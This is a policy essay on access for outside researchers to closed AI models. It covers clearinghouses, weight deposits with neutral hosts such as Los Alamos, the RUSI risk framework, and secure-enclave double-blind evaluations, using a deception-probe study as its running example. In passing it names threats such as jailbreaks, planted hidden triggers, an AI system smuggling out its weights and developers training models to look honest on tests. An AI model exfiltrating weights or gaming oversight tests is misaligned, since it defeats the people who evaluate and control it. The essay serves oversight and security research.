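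*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. That came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none grew too close to one company. The plan is modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The first TÜV grew out of an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person.

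The American counterpart is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, which the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2026. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits. This would be closer to the oversight of financial auditors than to a research programme, so the deception team would gain access only by becoming an accredited auditor or working for one.

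| Proposal | Host | Main powers | Who takes part | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023 | New international consortium | Sets standards, certifies evaluators and assigns them to models | Evaluators; developers, possibly without a vote | Undecided: companies, governments or both |
| Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024 | Existing public body, or one that industry funds | Vets researchers, allocates credits and authorises deeper access | Outside researchers; developers, by law if necessary | Public money or industry |
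| Koivula and Tlaie, 2025 | Independent non-profit | Chooses, pays and rotates assessors | Qualified assessors; leading AI companies | Levy on companies' AI spending, plus donations |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | New federal clearinghouse | Accredits auditors and assigns them to audits | Accredited firms; developers that opt in | Opt-in industry fee |

Two papers from 2024 on "model access governance", the study of who should get which kind of access, stop short of proposing a shared body. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that each developer publish its own policy. The policy would report how risky the model becomes under each kind of access and how risky each category of user is, and would commit the company to rules for granting and withdrawing access. Developers would still make all the decisions,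 though a clearinghouse could later hold them to what they had published. The second paper, by Kembery and colleagues, looks to the UN and the OECD for international agreement, but only as places to discuss common practice.

### Four design choices

The developer's power to refuse a request affects the deception team most. In 2022 Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board to assess researchers' requests and recommend the best ones, but developers could still reject or defer any of them. Harrington and Vermeulen prefer a rule closer to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information.

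Industry would fund two of the proposed schemes, the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse and Koivula and Tlaie's fund. A company that joined either one couldn't choose its own auditor. But neither scheme's funding would force a company to join, so a company could still refuse all auditors by staying out.

Harrington and Vermeulen would have an independent advisory panel judge projects' scientific merit, which they think it could do better than a regulator. The schemes for auditors mostly assess organisations instead of projects. Koivula and Tlaie would ask for a record of red-teaming and strong internal security, which an established evaluator such as METR has and a new university laboratory doesn't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest limiting the number of certificates for each type of risk, so that evaluators compete to be thorough. That may well produce better audits, but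 it would keep out people with an unusual idea and no track record.

Panels will also struggle to agree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports little agreement about which risks matter most and great difficulty in building tests that measure what assessors intend. A panel with both supporters and sceptics of deception probes might choose safer projects because everyone could accept them.

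Harrington and Vermeulen propose a detailed appeals process for researchers whose accounts a developer suspends. The developer would give reasons, independent reviewers would hear the case within a guaranteed time, and the outcome would be public. They propose no equivalent process for a team that the independent body itself turns down. Koivula and Tlaie would give assessors a protected way to report interference and would punish companies that retaliate, but these measures would help only assessors who already have work.

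The designs are least settled on the remaining choice, who sees the results before publication. Harrington and Vermeulen would settle it through consultation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want evaluators to tell one another and developers quickly about any dangerous new ability, much as security researchers share software flaws. A research paper needs a slightly different rule. The developer could have a fixed period to repair faults and point out secrets, so that it couldn't block a paper by reading it slowly, and the clearinghouse could rule on any cuts the developer requested.

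### One request from form to paper

Suppose NSF ran the body Harrington and Vermeulen proposed, and a new law limited developers to the two grounds for refusal in the European act. The deception team wants to run its whole probe experiment on closed models from two developers and needs both models to stay unchanged for six months.

A research team would first submit a form, which in Liang and colleagues' version would ask for the research goals, the type of access, an ethics statement and any related proposals. NSF would then check that the applicants belong to a research organisation. A university would pass easily, but Harrington and Vermeulen warn that European law may define the term in a way that excludes groups that also campaign. If one member of the team works for an advocacy group, the request could stall at this check.

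NSF next checks the members' identities and whether they can protect confidential material. One check should serve both developers, but it saves no work if either insists on repeating it. An expert panel then reviews the project. Presumably few people understand deception probes well, and NSF would have to exclude those who work for the developers. NAIRR can take nearly four months even though it doesn't have to negotiate over a model's internals.

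The request is most likely to fail when it reaches the developers. They can't refuse it just for disliking the team's last paper. But activations can reveal a model's weights, so a developer could plausibly refuse almost any request of this kind on security grounds. EU lawmakers wrote the rule, including its security exception, for data that platforms hold, not for a model's internals. NSF would need the power to overrule a refusal and engineers who could show that the experiment can run safely.

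One developer might refuse a research team's request while the other agrees to run the team's code on its own servers. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a procedure from the non-profit OpenMined for running the code this way. The developer gives the team a mock system with mock data, which the team uses to write its code. The developer then runs the finished code on the real model and returns the results.

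If the real activations differ from the mock ones, the probe may fail without the team knowing why. The researchers whose probe failed on Apertus could look inside the model and find the problem, but the deception team would have to guess, submit new code and wait for each result. It would also lose the comparison between two developers' models, which may have been its reason for using a clearinghouse.

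The study's prompts invite the model to lie, so the developer's monitoring may flag them as misuse and suspend the team's account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance. The developer could then compare the flagged prompts with the plan and restore the account. If the review took two months, the team would lose a third of the period in which the model stays unchanged.

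The last delay is the developer's review of the draft paper. By the time it ends, customers may have moved to a newer model, and the developer may argue that the findings are out of date. This is a good reason to agree on the length of the review before the study starts.

### How much shared vetting saves

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a system in which developers, evaluators and regulators must all deal with one another separately, and propose a central body so that each would deal only with it. They are right that this would simplify checks on people, but they exaggerate how much it would simplify deeper research.

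Suppose 100 teams each want models from three developers. Without a clearinghouse, the developers carry out 300 checks on the teams. With one, each team is checked once, for a total of 100. But each developer still has to work out how each experiment would run on its own system, which means 300 technical reviews either way. If a technical review takes as much work as a check on a team, the total falls by a third, from 600 units of work to 400. If the studies only send prompts, the technical reviews are trivial and the reduction approaches two thirds. For a team that wants only one developer's model, a clearinghouse doesn't reduce the number of checks.

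Shared vetting therefore saves the most on the kind of access that researchers can already buy. These savings justify a clearinghouse only if it is cheap to run. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of running a much larger American testing center at $67 million to $155 million a year, but that includes secure computers and the center's own evaluations. NAIRR's new operations center, at $7 million a year, is a closer guide to the cost of handling applications.

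The better argument for a clearinghouse is independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that when developers choose their own evaluators, evaluators may compete by being lenient. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. According to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, its 2026 policy framework calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for evaluators. For now, however, the industry is moving towards auditors that companies hire themselves. On 6 December 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

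### One gate or several

A team that OpenAI turns down today can still apply to Anthropic. With a single clearinghouse, a refusal would deny the team access to every developer's models, and a panel's prejudice against one line of research would affect the whole field. It would be a serious fault if researchers could not appeal the clearinghouse's decisions.

Harrington and Vermeulen describe a partial remedy proposed by Longpre and colleagues, in which several organisations would each receive a key to a developer's API, authorise researchers in their own networks and take responsibility for any misuse. A team rejected by one organisation could then try another. However, organisations that answer for misuse will tend to admit people they already know, so researchers without connections would still lack access.

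A federal clearinghouse could also become secretive, a criticism that the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes of the early-access framework that followed Executive Order 14409. To improve that framework, Mingyan Liu proposes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. Liu objects to one official both setting the standard and deciding who meets it. The same objection would apply to a clearinghouse that wrote its own admission rules and ruled on appeals against its own decisions.

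Garcia and Siegel Singh also worry about political control. They propose private firms as auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. But a federal body would still accredit those firms and assign their work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests giving the evaluations to established public-interest institutions, pairing an organisation like the research institute RAND with a civil-rights group like the Center for Democracy and Technology. A government would find it harder to redirect such a pair, though neither organisation could compel a developer to cooperate.

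### Researchers from rival states

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that an international consortium could recruit from the whole world if citizenship rules and national security concerns didn't restrict it. They point out that only a modest fraction of the world's AI researchers would qualify for NAIRR, and they want members from the Global South. They don't recommend a single way to govern the consortium, but expect that it would probably have to be a new type of institution. They discuss the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where states pay according to the size of their economies but each has one vote. Larger contributors have sometimes sought more influence, mostly without success.

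CERN's members share machines they paid for together, but private companies own the closed models, and their governments can block access. In June, the United States told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and a vote of the consortium's members couldn't have lifted that order. An American developer would also be unlikely to let a team from a Chinese university run code on its newest model, whatever an international panel thought of the project.

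Scale AI, a company that sells AI evaluations, expects that Chinese laboratories won't voluntarily give the United States access to their models. Researchers can already download many Chinese models, so a joint US-Chinese clearinghouse would have to offer more, such as access to closed or unreleased ones, and neither side has much reason to grant that access first.

One way around this is to set different rules for different levels of access. Vetted researchers from any country could send prompts to models already on sale, while work on a model's internals would need the consent of the developer's government. This would keep the single application but give up the principle that the same rules apply to everyone.

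A clearinghouse may be easier to start in one jurisdiction. The EU already has part of the legal basis, because its code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Academic researchers would still need a rule that counted them as evaluators and let them choose their own questions.

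## Depositing closed model weights with a neutral host

A clearinghouse would leave each closed model on its developer's servers, where the developer could watch the experiments, delay them or withdraw the model. Under a weight deposit, the developer would instead give a copy of the weights to a neutral host, such as a university, a national laboratory or a foundation. The host would run experiments for approved researchers on its own computers and return the results, but it would never release the weights. Shevlane's hub and Bau's network of disinterested hosts were early outlines of this idea, but they left open the terms on which a company would hand over a copy of its most valuable asset.

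Suppose a developer deposits a model that the university team studying deception wants to use, delivering the weights and the software that runs them. The host installs both and computes a fingerprint of the weights file, a short string that would change if anyone altered a single weight. After approving the team's plan, the host accepts the team's code through an interface like NDIF's, runs it on the model and checks what leaves the server. The team trains its probe, tests what happens when it suppresses the signal, and downloads only the probe and the scores. The host then deletes any copy of the model that the team altered.

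### What a deposit would add

A developer that runs an outside team's experiment on its own servers can see every prompt and line of code, so it learns what the team suspects before the team has a result. It could prepare a rebuttal, or train the next version of the model to look honest on that test. Even if it does neither, researchers who expect the company to read everything may avoid the most awkward questions. With a neutral host, the developer might first hear of the study when it receives the draft paper.

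The team could also work on the real model from the start instead of writing its code against mock data. If the probe failed, the team could inspect the real activations, find the problem and try again the same afternoon.

Depositing the weights would also let other researchers repeat the work. Someone who doubted the team's probe could run the same code on the same weights three years later, with new questions, and use the fingerprint to confirm that the model hadn't changed. At present, nobody outside the company can do this after it withdraws a closed model.

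However, findings about the deposited weights might not hold for the service that customers use, because companies add hidden instructions, filters and tools to a model before they sell it, and they update it. The host would also need to know that the developer had delivered the same weights it sells. It could send identical prompts to the deposited model and the commercial service and compare the answers, but it would have to repeat the check, and probably ask for a new file, after each update.

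### Current and retired models

If someone stole a current model, the developer would lose exclusive control of a product it was selling. Theft of a retired model would do less damage because the model no longer earns much. But its weights could reveal design choices that the company still uses, and a model that can break into computer networks keeps that ability after its retirement.

If companies deposited models only on retirement, researchers would get them late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, so the host would have waited 22 months for it. The deception team could still use old models to check published results and trace how a deception signal changes from one generation to the next, but it couldn't use them to test a company's claims about the model it currently sells.

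Anthropic has made the most specific commitments about old models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic listed limits on research among the downsides of retiring models, but said it can't keep them all available because the cost grows roughly in proportion to their number.

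The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything seen at other AI laboratories, and called for practical ways to keep some access to old models. Anthropic promised only to store the weights, so researchers gain no right to use them, and the promise need not outlast the company. Depositing the weights with a neutral host could fix both problems.

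Anthropic has gone further for Opus 3. Paying users can still talk to it, and anyone can request it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company intends to grant those requests liberally but hasn't committed to doing the same for other models. This access doesn't include the model's activations, so the deception team could compare Opus 3's answers with those of newer models but couldn't train a probe on it.

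There is also an argument against keeping some weights at all. *On model weight preservation* discusses a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons. Its developer must be able to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights afterwards may be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. A deposit would make the shutdown harder, since the developer would also have to get the host to destroy its copy.

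Retired models with no unusually dangerous abilities are therefore the easiest to deposit first. Depositing them would help researchers check and compare results, but not oversee the newest systems.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The closest real case involved a model that was current at the time. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear security laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. For nuclear security work there would be "careful and selective review of use cases", and OpenAI researchers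 with security clearances would advise on safety. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network.

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. By late August it was running on a classified network, and the laboratory listed its future uses as national security science, such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

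OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) still described Venado as a shared resource for the nuclear security laboratories, without naming the model installed there. Most of what the announcement offered scientists runs through OpenAI's own services. The company pledged $4 million of access to its coding tool, Codex, for about 2,000 researchers at national laboratories and universities, and early access to selected models for trusted laboratory leaders.

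Developers will sometimes let another organisation hold the weights of a current closed model, as OpenAI has done with Los Alamos. The weights are on a government machine with no internet connection, where OpenAI presumably can't monitor each user's work remotely.

The Los Alamos deployment is much weaker evidence that a company would deposit its weights for research on the model itself. Vox reports that users reach o3 from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. They use it as a tool, and neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has announced that anyone may read its activations or retrain it. The deception team couldn't apply, because the model serves staff of three nuclear laboratories. Los Alamos does study the risks of OpenAI's models, but as OpenAI's partner. In one study of whether AI helps novices carry out biology experiments, OpenAI supplied the models and insights into how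 they work, and Los Alamos contributed the experimental design.

The case also shows two problems for a neutral host. One is that the host's priorities may change. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, it cut off some scientific projects already under way. A university might similarly reassign its machine if a large grant required it, and the deception team would lose access even though the developer had done nothing.

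The host's own staff will also want to use the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the model there was immediately overwhelming and that people had become dependent on it surprisingly fast. A host with one strong model and limited computing would have to decide whether a chemist who wants help with code comes before a safety researcher who wants to stop the model halfway through a run.

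Los Alamos may soon have room for less secret work. In July, the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories (NNSA, 2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers there, Mission and Vision. Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other for less classified science. But researchers working from another university would need a network connection, which makes the weights easier to steal. Requiring visits to a secure room instead would protect the weights better but exclude anyone who couldn't travel or pass the security checks.

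Other government users reach closed models as customers of a service. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise that a federal security programme had authorised. Large customers can also ask for special versions. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The deception team would also like a model that refuses less, but it has far less buying power than the military.

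Cloud companies are closer to hosts, because they run closed models on their own machines. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, but it isn't neutral, because it is OpenAI's business partner. Its customers also get the ordinary commercial product, which doesn't give deep enough access for the deception study.

### RUSI's map of the risks

The most detailed public account of what could go wrong is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert 2026), from a RUSI taskforce. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in total. Hurel and colleagues studied outside evaluators' access to closed models before and after release, not weight deposits, but most of the threats they describe would also apply to a host. Google sponsored the project, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists people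 from Google and Google DeepMind as members, alongside evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI. Google has an interest in the security of closed models, though Hurel and colleagues argue for wider access with better controls.

They sort the risks into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
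- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without altering the model.
- Accidental exposure: an error reveals sensitive material.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains an authorised user's login.
- Access persistence: access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

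In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Such a leak can lead to weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm. A neutral host removes the risk of researchers leaking the weights because they never receive the file.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

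| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
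| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They rank the dangers but don't give the probability of each, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Even so, the matrix helps to show where a host would be weakest.

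The deception team needs to read and change internals. Changing internals has four high ratings, more than any other kind of access, and reading them has the only high rating for theft. That theft rating is high because the category combines weights with activations. A host could let the team read activations without giving it access to the weights. The team would then pose less risk than the ratings in the matrix indicate, provided the host also limited downloads so that nobody could reconstruct the weights from activations.

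Letting researchers change a model's internals also carries different risks at a host. A developer fears that an altered model will reach its customers, but a deposited model has no customers. If each team works on a temporary copy, its changes affect nobody else. The remaining risk is that a copy without safeguards could be stolen or leaked, which would be worse than the theft of the ordinary version.

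Infrastructure is the hardest part to secure. The host's engineers would control the machines that hold the weights, and in the matrix, stolen credentials and lingering access are high risks at that level. Hurel and colleagues note that infrastructure access is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Even if the host vetted researchers perfectly, an attacker could still take the weights using a system administrator's stolen password.

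They propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, they recommend sealed areas inside processors, systems from which users can't export data, logs of each session, staff screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To protect against stolen credentials and lingering access, they recommend hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and a security assessment of the evaluator before work begins. To make the model harder to reconstruct, the developer would offer interfaces tailored to the task and forbid evaluators from collecting outputs to train an imitation.

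The recommended controls against jailbreaks include isolated systems for fine-tuning and an agreed procedure for disclosing flaws. Those against accidental exposure include training and a duty to report incidents. Evaluators would have a fixed number of hours to tell the developer about any dangerous ability they find. Researchers acting in good faith would have some protection from liability.

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls, since developers normally run the models. In a deposit, the host would take over that work and would need a security team as well as computers. It would also have to review session logs itself and give the developer only evidence of theft or serious danger, because a developer that could read the logs could monitor the research again.

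### The added risk of theft

Depositing the weights with a host creates a second copy that could be stolen. Suppose the chance of theft in a given year is 2% at the developer and 3% at the host, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%, which is more than double the risk without the deposit.

At the same illustrative rates, the gap widens over five years, with about a 9.6% chance of a theft without the host and 22.4% with it. Three hosts at 3% each would raise the yearly chance to 10.6%, which is a good reason to have one secure host instead of several convenient ones.

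The host's own security matters most. If it could cut its yearly risk to 0.5%, the combined risk would be about 2.5%, only half a point above the developer's alone. Few universities could plausibly do better than a company that spends heavily on security. Attackers' tools are also improving quickly, as the OpenAI models that AISI tested in December show.

The two risks may also not be independent. If the same spies or software flaw tended to defeat both organisations in the same year, the combined chance would be lower than 4.9%, and would fall to 3% if every year with a theft at the developer also had one at the host. But a connection between the organisations for deliveries and updates could give a thief inside the host a route to the developer, which would raise the developer's 2% risk.

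The expected loss from a deposit depends as much on the damage a theft would do as on its probability. Suppose, again as an illustration, that losing a retired model would do a tenth of the damage of losing a current one. With the same host and security, depositing the retired model would then add a tenth as much expected loss. A developer might reasonably accept the risk for an old model and refuse it for a new one.

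### The contract

The developer would presumably keep ownership of the weights and license the host to run them, copy them within its facility and alter temporary copies. The contract should also cover what the research produces. The deception team could own its probe, measurements and paper, while the developer would own any retrained version of the model, which would stay at the host. After the experience at Los Alamos, it would also be sensible to reserve a share of the machine for outside researchers and bar the host's staff from using the model for their own work.

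Liability for theft is harder to settle. If, for illustration, the theft of a current model would cost its developer $1 billion and had a 3% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $30 million a year, more than four times the annual budget of NAIRR's new operations center. No university or small foundation could promise to cover the full loss, so the contract would probably cap the host's liability except in cases of gross negligence. The developer would bear the rest, which would give it a strong reason to demand control over security.

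If the developer's own staff inspected the host, they could learn about the research. An independent security firm could inspect the host instead and report faults in its defences without describing the experiments. The developer could keep the right to suspend the deposit if the host failed to repair a serious fault in time.

Developers want to be able to recall their models, while researchers need the weights to remain available so that others can repeat their work. One compromise is a minimum term, perhaps ten years, with earlier deletion only in emergencies that an independent expert confirms. If a model proves extremely dangerous, the host would have to delete the file or shut the system down at once, and the expert would review the decision afterwards. The contract should also bind whoever buys the developer or takes over its assets, since Anthropic's promise to keep old weights, for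 example, covers only the company's lifetime. After a deletion, the developer would still have to trust that the host had erased every backup.

A private contract cannot override a government order. The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals led Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). An American host with the same weights would probably face the same restrictions, and foreign students and staff could lose access overnight. A host abroad might not help, because the US government could try to stop the developer from sending the weights there.

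Courts and police could also demand the weights or the records of who did what with them. The contract could require the host to warn the developer and the researchers where the law allows, to hand over as little as possible and to challenge demands that are too broad. A national laboratory would find it hard to resist its own government, and a foundation would need money for lawyers. The host can reduce what anyone could seize by deleting researchers' prompts soon after each study and keeping only the records it needs to investigate a theft, such as who logged in and how much data left the system.

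## Secure hardware and cryptography in place of trust

A contract can forbid a neutral host's engineers from copying the weights, but they could still do so. Another approach is to run each experiment on a machine whose owner can't read what is inside. Most of the intermediary would then be a technical system. The developer wouldn't have to trust the host's staff with the weights, and the university team studying deception wouldn't have to trust the developer to ignore its test questions.

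Secure hardware and cryptography appeal most when neither the evaluator nor the developer wants to share what it has first. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice, in which an evaluator either sends its questions to the developer in plain text through an API or asks for the weights, which developers almost never hand over. If the questions get into a model's training data, its later scores are inflated, and the paper cites evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to store the questions, but outsiders can't check that promise, and an honest company could still break it by accident.

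### Structured transparency

The general aim is to let people learn one agreed thing from private material and nothing else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides this into five problems and compares them to sending a letter. The deception study raises all five:

- Input privacy is the envelope. The team must not see the weights, and the developer must not see the questions.
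- Output privacy means leaving sensitive details out of the letter. The result must not let a reader work out the weights or the questions.
- Input verification is the signature. The team wants proof that it is testing the model the developer actually sells.
- Output verification is the wax seal. Both sides want proof that the score came from the agreed code and that nobody changed it afterwards.
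- Flow governance covers who may change the arrangement. The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

Privacy and verification conflict, because the more one side hides, the less the other can check. Secure hardware eases this conflict for input privacy and output verification, but does much less for output privacy and governance.

### How a sealed processor works

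Companies routinely encrypt files on a disk and data on a network. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it, so an administrator can read the data from the machine's memory. A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, prevents this. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software can read the key, so an administrator who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

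The team also needs to know which program is running in the enclave, since a sealed program could still email the team's questions to the developer. Attestation lets it check. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, from the startup code through the operating system to the application. The chip signs the list of fingerprints and sends it to whoever asks.

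The team includes a random number in its request, and the chip puts that number in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and only that enclave can decrypt what the team encrypts with the key.

A fingerprint is useful only if the team knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues propose building the software from public source code so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. The team can repeat the build itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. One honest person can expose a swap if they get a different fingerprint and publish it.

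Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is secret. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because that software is the same for every customer, so the machine's owner can't alter it to attack one victim. In their account, the owner and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

### One private evaluation, step by step

Suppose the deception team has 1,000 secret questions and a method for training a probe, and a developer agrees to let it test a closed model. The two sides agree that only the probe's accuracy will leave the enclave. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose would go roughly as follows:

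1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. It can switch the enclave off later but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks for an attestation and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If any differ, it sends nothing.
3. The developer supplies a mock model for the team to write its code against.
4. The developer encrypts its real weights and the team encrypts its questions. Each sends the enclave its decryption key in a form that only the enclave can open.
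5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave won't run anything until both have done so.
6. The enclave trains and tests the probe, sends the accuracy score to whoever the two sides named, and shuts down.

Approving the code is difficult because the code can be secret too. The developer's program for running the model may reveal the model's design, and the team's scoring program may reveal what the team suspects. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave. The team could then approve code that it can't fully read. This works only if the developer wrote its software with the listed operations, and large companies often write their own operations.

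### Trials from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined writes PySyft, the software that manages these approvals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's 2024 trial of the method with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset instead of its confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

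The evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation. This is useful evidence about procedure but not about trust, because neither organisation put a real secret at risk. The tester could also see the model's whole architecture, which few developers would accept for a closed model.

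After an honest audit, a customer still can't tell whether the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested. In *Attestable Audits*, a Cambridge team (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) has the enclave publish a signed record that ties the audit's score to fingerprints of the weights, code and questions. The developer then runs its public service in an enclave, and each customer can check that the service's weights match the record. Without this check, a neutral host would have to keep comparing answers to confirm that it had the right model. The method works only if the developer runs its whole service inside enclaves.

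Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors because the enclaves they rented didn't support GPUs. To fit the model into memory, they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the fuller version on a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. Using ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again.

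These speeds would rule out any sizable study. If the deception team asked 1,000 questions 100 times each and got 300 tokens per answer, generating the answers would take one such enclave about six months and the GPU about 41 hours. NVIDIA puts the slowdown from its GPUs' sealed mode at under 5%, which would add about two hours, but neither OpenMined trial measured this. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished GPU version to have a larger overhead of perhaps five times.

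The first trial on a closed model came in August 2026. In Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Google DeepMind announced that two outside groups had tested a Gemini model on questions that Google couldn't see. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, took unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about harmful content in the local context.

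The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single H100. AVERI's staff decrypted its answers and graded them. The test showed the public that the method works, but according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score.

Both sides had real secrets to protect here, which makes this much better evidence than the 2024 trial. But it fell short of the design in three ways. Google couldn't easily rebuild its software from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted code that it could neither inspect in full nor check against the list of safe operations. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's fingerprint, because each build uses a private signing key. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

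Google therefore developed the model being tested, owned the machine and checked the proof. The argument that the machine's owner would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer is weaker when the owner already wants to see the questions. AVERI was still better protected than it would have been with an ordinary API, because Google would have had to subvert its own security product to see the questions instead of just reading a log. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge all three shortcomings.

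Model size is another limit. Flash Lite, the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 models, fitted on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and the connections between them would also have to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues describe such clusters as their next step. The timing of traffic between GPUs could also reveal something about a model's design, according to the report on the 2024 trial.

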